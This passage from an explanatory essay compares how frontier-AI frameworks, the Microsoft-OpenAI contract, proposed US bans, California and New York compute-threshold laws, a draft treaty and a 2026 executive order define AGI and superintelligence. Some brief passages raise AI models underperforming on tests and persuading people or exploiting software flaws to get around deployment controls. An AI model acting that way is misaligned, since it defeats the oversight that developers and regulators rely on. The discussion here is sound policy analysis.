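Such thresholds are more practical than an "AGI" threshold. A model with no long-term memory might fail every definition of AGI and still help someone make a weapon. A company that learned its model was an AGI would still not know whether to improve its computer security or screen its customers. Biologists and security experts can also help set a threshold in their own field without agreeing on what intelligence is.

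A company's own use of a model to automate research can be dangerous too, so testing before public release is not enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) therefore separates three stages. During research, the company keeps models in isolated environments. When its staff use them, it tests their alignment and watches them closely. When it releases them to the public, it adds protections against misuse.

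The method is weakest against dangers that nobody has thought of. A general AI might find a way to cause harm that fits none of the company's categories, and the more it surpasses its testers, the more such ways it could find. Failing a test also shows that a model lacks an ability only if the model was really trying. The threshold for automated AI research is useful partly because a model that reaches it could soon lead to successors that make all the other tests out of date. Of the thresholds in these frameworks, it is the closest to a line between AGI and ASI.

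### Power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety planning should focus on power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that intelligence does not automatically bring power. A superhuman chess program has almost no power, while a mediocre program that controls a city's water supply has a great deal because people gave it control.

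Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend planning around how people deploy AI. An organization can limit what a system is allowed to do, keep records, require approval for risky actions and install automatic cut-offs, as it would for other machinery. They expect AI to spread slowly through hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes have serious consequences, which would give society time to adapt. The hospital in the example could bar AI from ordering bacteria or starting a trial, and it would not need to know how intelligent the AI is to do so.

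OpenAI treats this view as one of two schools of thought. It thinks conventional policy, with few additional rules for most developers, suits AI roughly as capable as the systems that existed when it wrote, but it treats superintelligence differently. This makes the distinction between AGI and ASI central to planning again, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want to plan without it.

Their advice is sound for any system, but it assumes that AI will have only the power people choose to give it. A sufficiently capable AI might persuade someone to approve an action or find a way around the controls. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has already found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that would let a program gain permissions nobody had granted it. The AI also drafted repairs, but an AI could use the same skill to get around a deployment rule enforced by software.

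## What the distinction changes in laws, contracts and treaties

From 2019 until April 2026, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI worth billions of dollars depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in return for a license to its technology, but the license covered only "pre-AGI" systems. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reported that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, as its charter defines the term.

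OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, and the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" left plenty of room for argument. According to documents described in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the companies later added the requirement that a system be able to earn OpenAI's early investors their maximum return, about $100 billion.

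Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but the test depended on what a system could earn, so someone would still have had to forecast its profits. Profit was also a poor measure of generality. A single hugely profitable product might pass the test, while a system that matched people at everything might fail because competition kept prices low.

In October 2025, the companies took the final decision away from the board. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it, as OpenAI (2025) announced. Three things still depended on the result:

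- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology lasted only until AGI.
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first.
- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI.

Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if they were AGI, so a declaration of AGI could no longer end all of Microsoft's access. Siegler thought the panel was an improvement on the board but asked who would be on it, and how its members could define AGI when nobody else could.

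Under the same agreement, Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology to develop AGI, but it had to keep the computing power for those models below set thresholds until somebody declared that AGI had been achieved. This limit was more practical because engineers could check it before they started training, without deciding what AGI is.

In April, Microsoft (2026) announced terms that replaced the remaining AGI conditions with dates. Microsoft has a non-exclusive license until 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, concluded from that phrase that the clause was no longer in effect. Brockman's remark in September that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract is consistent with this reading. The payments would have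 stopped under the 2025 terms if OpenAI had formally declared Astra to be AGI and the panel had agreed, but a declaration would change nothing under the current terms.

### A ban on superintelligence but not on AGI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories want governments to ban work on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice among the first to sign. The institute later reported more than 65,000 signatories in *Over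 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

The call for a ban does not define superintelligence, but an introductory paragraph, quoted in Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition and much more demanding than any common definition of AGI. A company could build a system that matched skilled adults at every kind of office work without doing anything the signatories want to ban.

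A regulator could not use this description to stop a project in advance, because it applies only to what a finished system can do. Nobody can reliably tell from a training plan whether the result will outperform all humans or only most of them, and testing would answer the question only after the developer had built the system. If AI research speeds up as much as some forecasters expect, a prohibited ASI might also follow a permitted AGI within a few months.

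The conditions for lifting the ban are a little easier to apply. Polls can measure public support, although the signatories did not say how much is enough. "Broad scientific consensus" would need a threshold and a list of the scientists who count. Anyone who drafted the law would have to fill these gaps, though they are not a serious fault in a public appeal, which only has to persuade people that a law is needed.

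### Matching people or exceeding them

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term in two ways. The first definition covers AI with abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, as well as AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

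With the word "match", the bill would ban AGI under the name of superintelligence, because most researchers use "AGI" to mean AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both described a narrower ban, on AI that "exceeds" human cognition. The sponsors' summary is probably the better guide to what the bill covers, though only the text of the bill would have legal force.

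Neither version specifies which humans the AI has to match. GPT-6 Astra is already better than most people at mathematics, programming and learning unfamiliar games, but a court may or may not count these as a broad range. The wording about easy modification adds to the uncertainty, because changing the software around Astra was enough to raise its ARC-AGI-3 score sharply. These uncertainties matter more in a criminal law than in a research paper, because violators could face up to 20 years in prison and US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

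The bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Testers can check a trained model for these abilities, much as companies do for their own capability thresholds. But if deception includes any ability to mislead, a poker program that can bluff would meet that criterion, and so would any chatbot, since it can write a convincing lie on request.

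The bill would require developers to submit a plan to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before they began building a system, and to get the department's approval before releasing it to the public. From the plan, the department could check the amount of computing power, the training data and the intended use, but it would have to guess what abilities would result. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until the department had written its rules. Cappelletti gave the bill little chance of passing in the Congress of the time. It will lapse in January 2027 if it has not passed, although its sponsors could introduce it again.

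An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, includes both a definition of superintelligence and a measurable threshold. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It also describes superintelligence as matching or exceeding people, but across *most* domains, and adds conditions such as working autonomously for long periods. Developers would have to submit any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual additions and multiplications) to a government testing program, whether or not the system fits that description.

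### Limits on computation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, relies even more heavily on computation in its draft treaty of November 2025. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that, the draft prohibits training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, requires monitoring from 10²² upwards, and treats unauthorized training beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

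Inspectors could enforce this by tracking chips. Countries would have to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under monitoring. In training, one H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so even the largest unmonitored cluster would need about five years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴ operations.

The draft would ban far more than superintelligence. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which is 20 times the limit, and GPT-4 fell far short of AGI on the ten-ability test. People could keep using existing AI, but developers could not train another GPT-4 by the same methods. The institute accepts this restriction because it believes nobody knows how close a larger training run would come to superintelligence. Someone who expects years of warning between AGI and ASI will find the limit much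 too strict.

California and New York use computation to decide which developers must follow their rules, not what to ban. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Reaching that threshold would take about 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days. These developers must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

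Neither law requires anyone to decide whether a model is an AGI. A developer knows how many operations it plans to use before it spends the money, and an auditor can compare the figure with records from the data center. Revenue appears in a company's accounts. The thresholds also spare universities and small companies the paperwork and are hard to dispute in court. Computation is also a reasonable stand-in for ability, since models trained with more of it have generally been more capable.

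The objection is that "generally" allows exceptions. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which rivaled the leading American models of the time using only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in training, 3% of California's threshold. Developers can train a small model on a large model's answers, or let it compute for longer when answering, which adds nothing to the training total. Better methods also make any fixed threshold less effective each year. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps falling by two-thirds a year, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations today could take 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

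A revenue threshold in the rules for large developers could exempt a company that trains one of the most capable models in the world but has little revenue. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, for example, to build superintelligence before selling any other product.

Lawmakers can partly fix these problems by revising the numbers. SB 53 requires a state agency to review its definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes. The draft treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, which protects its threshold but requires inspectors to monitor what scientists work on. A third option is to use computation only to choose which models to test, and to base further decisions on the test results. This seems the best use of computation thresholds, since computation is easy to check but only loosely related to danger, although a dangerous model below the threshold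 would still go untested.

### When all AI is "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". He had said the previous week that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call. The change applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to existing laws, regulations or contracts, as Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains.

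The order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence in 15 U.S.C. § 9401, which is a machine-based system that can pursue human-defined objectives by making "predictions, recommendations or decisions". A spam filter meets this definition, so it counts as "Super Intelligence" in a federal report, although it would not count as AGI or ASI under any definition discussed so far.

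This may change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The deadline passed on November 28, and no proposal seems to have been published.

On the day of the order, technology executives also signed a separate agreement at the White House. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, calls it an "SI accord", and its full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It consists of voluntary commitments about the companies' AI in general, rather than about AI that surpasses people.

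Readers who compare official texts can now make two opposite mistakes. They may think that two documents are about different things when only the name has changed. Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses the old term for the technology that his September order renamed, and a search of federal websites for "artificial intelligence" may miss whatever agencies have published since. Readers may also assume that a shared name means a shared subject. Somebody who read the Statement on Superintelligence next to a recent federal website might conclude that the government was promoting exactly what the signatories want to ban, when the government's term "super intelligence" covers even spam filters.

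Usage is inconsistent even within the government. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that first describes a project as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then refers to "AI" four times. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu predicts that from 2027 Congress will use "SI" only for models at or near real superintelligence, which would give the abbreviation one meaning in Congress and another in the agencies. A company that sells the same software to a federal agency and the state of California may have to describe it differently to each.

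The government writes the term as two capitalized words and researchers usually write it as one, but journalists use both spellings, so the definition is a safer guide than the spelling. A document that refers to section 9401 covers all AI, whatever name it uses.

### One system, two developers

Suppose a start-up with $200 million in annual revenue uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations to build the system discussed earlier, which performs at the level of a typical specialist in every field but is superhuman in none. A large company with $5 billion in revenue builds an equally capable one using 3 × 10²⁶.

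| Text | Covers the start-up's system? | Covers the large company's system? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | No |
| Sanders-Casar bill, in its sponsors' words | Yes, banned | Yes, banned |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, testing requirement | No | Yes |
| Draft treaty | Yes, banned | Yes, banned |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, including the rules for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes |
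| Executive order of September 2026 | Only renamed | Only renamed |
| White House accord | Only if the start-up joined | Only if the company joined |

The state laws and the testing requirement treat two equally capable systems differently, but developers can check in advance whether the rules apply. The Sanders-Casar bill treats the two systems alike, but the regulator might not know that either was illegal until somebody had built and tested it. If the bill said "exceed" instead of "match or exceed", a system's legality would depend on whether the court compared it with the median adult or with specialists.

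If OpenAI had built the system before April 2026, the Microsoft contract would have raised the same problem. A system that equals specialists does not clearly "outperform humans" at their work, although it could probably have earned $100 billion. The panel would have had to decide, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have depended on its decision.

The Statement's description does not cover a single copy of the system, but it might cover thousands of fast copies working together. Neither the Statement nor the sponsors' summary of the Sanders-Casar bill specifies whether to judge copies individually or together. This hardly matters for the bill, since one copy is already enough for it to apply, but it could determine whether the system is legal under a ban limited to superintelligence.
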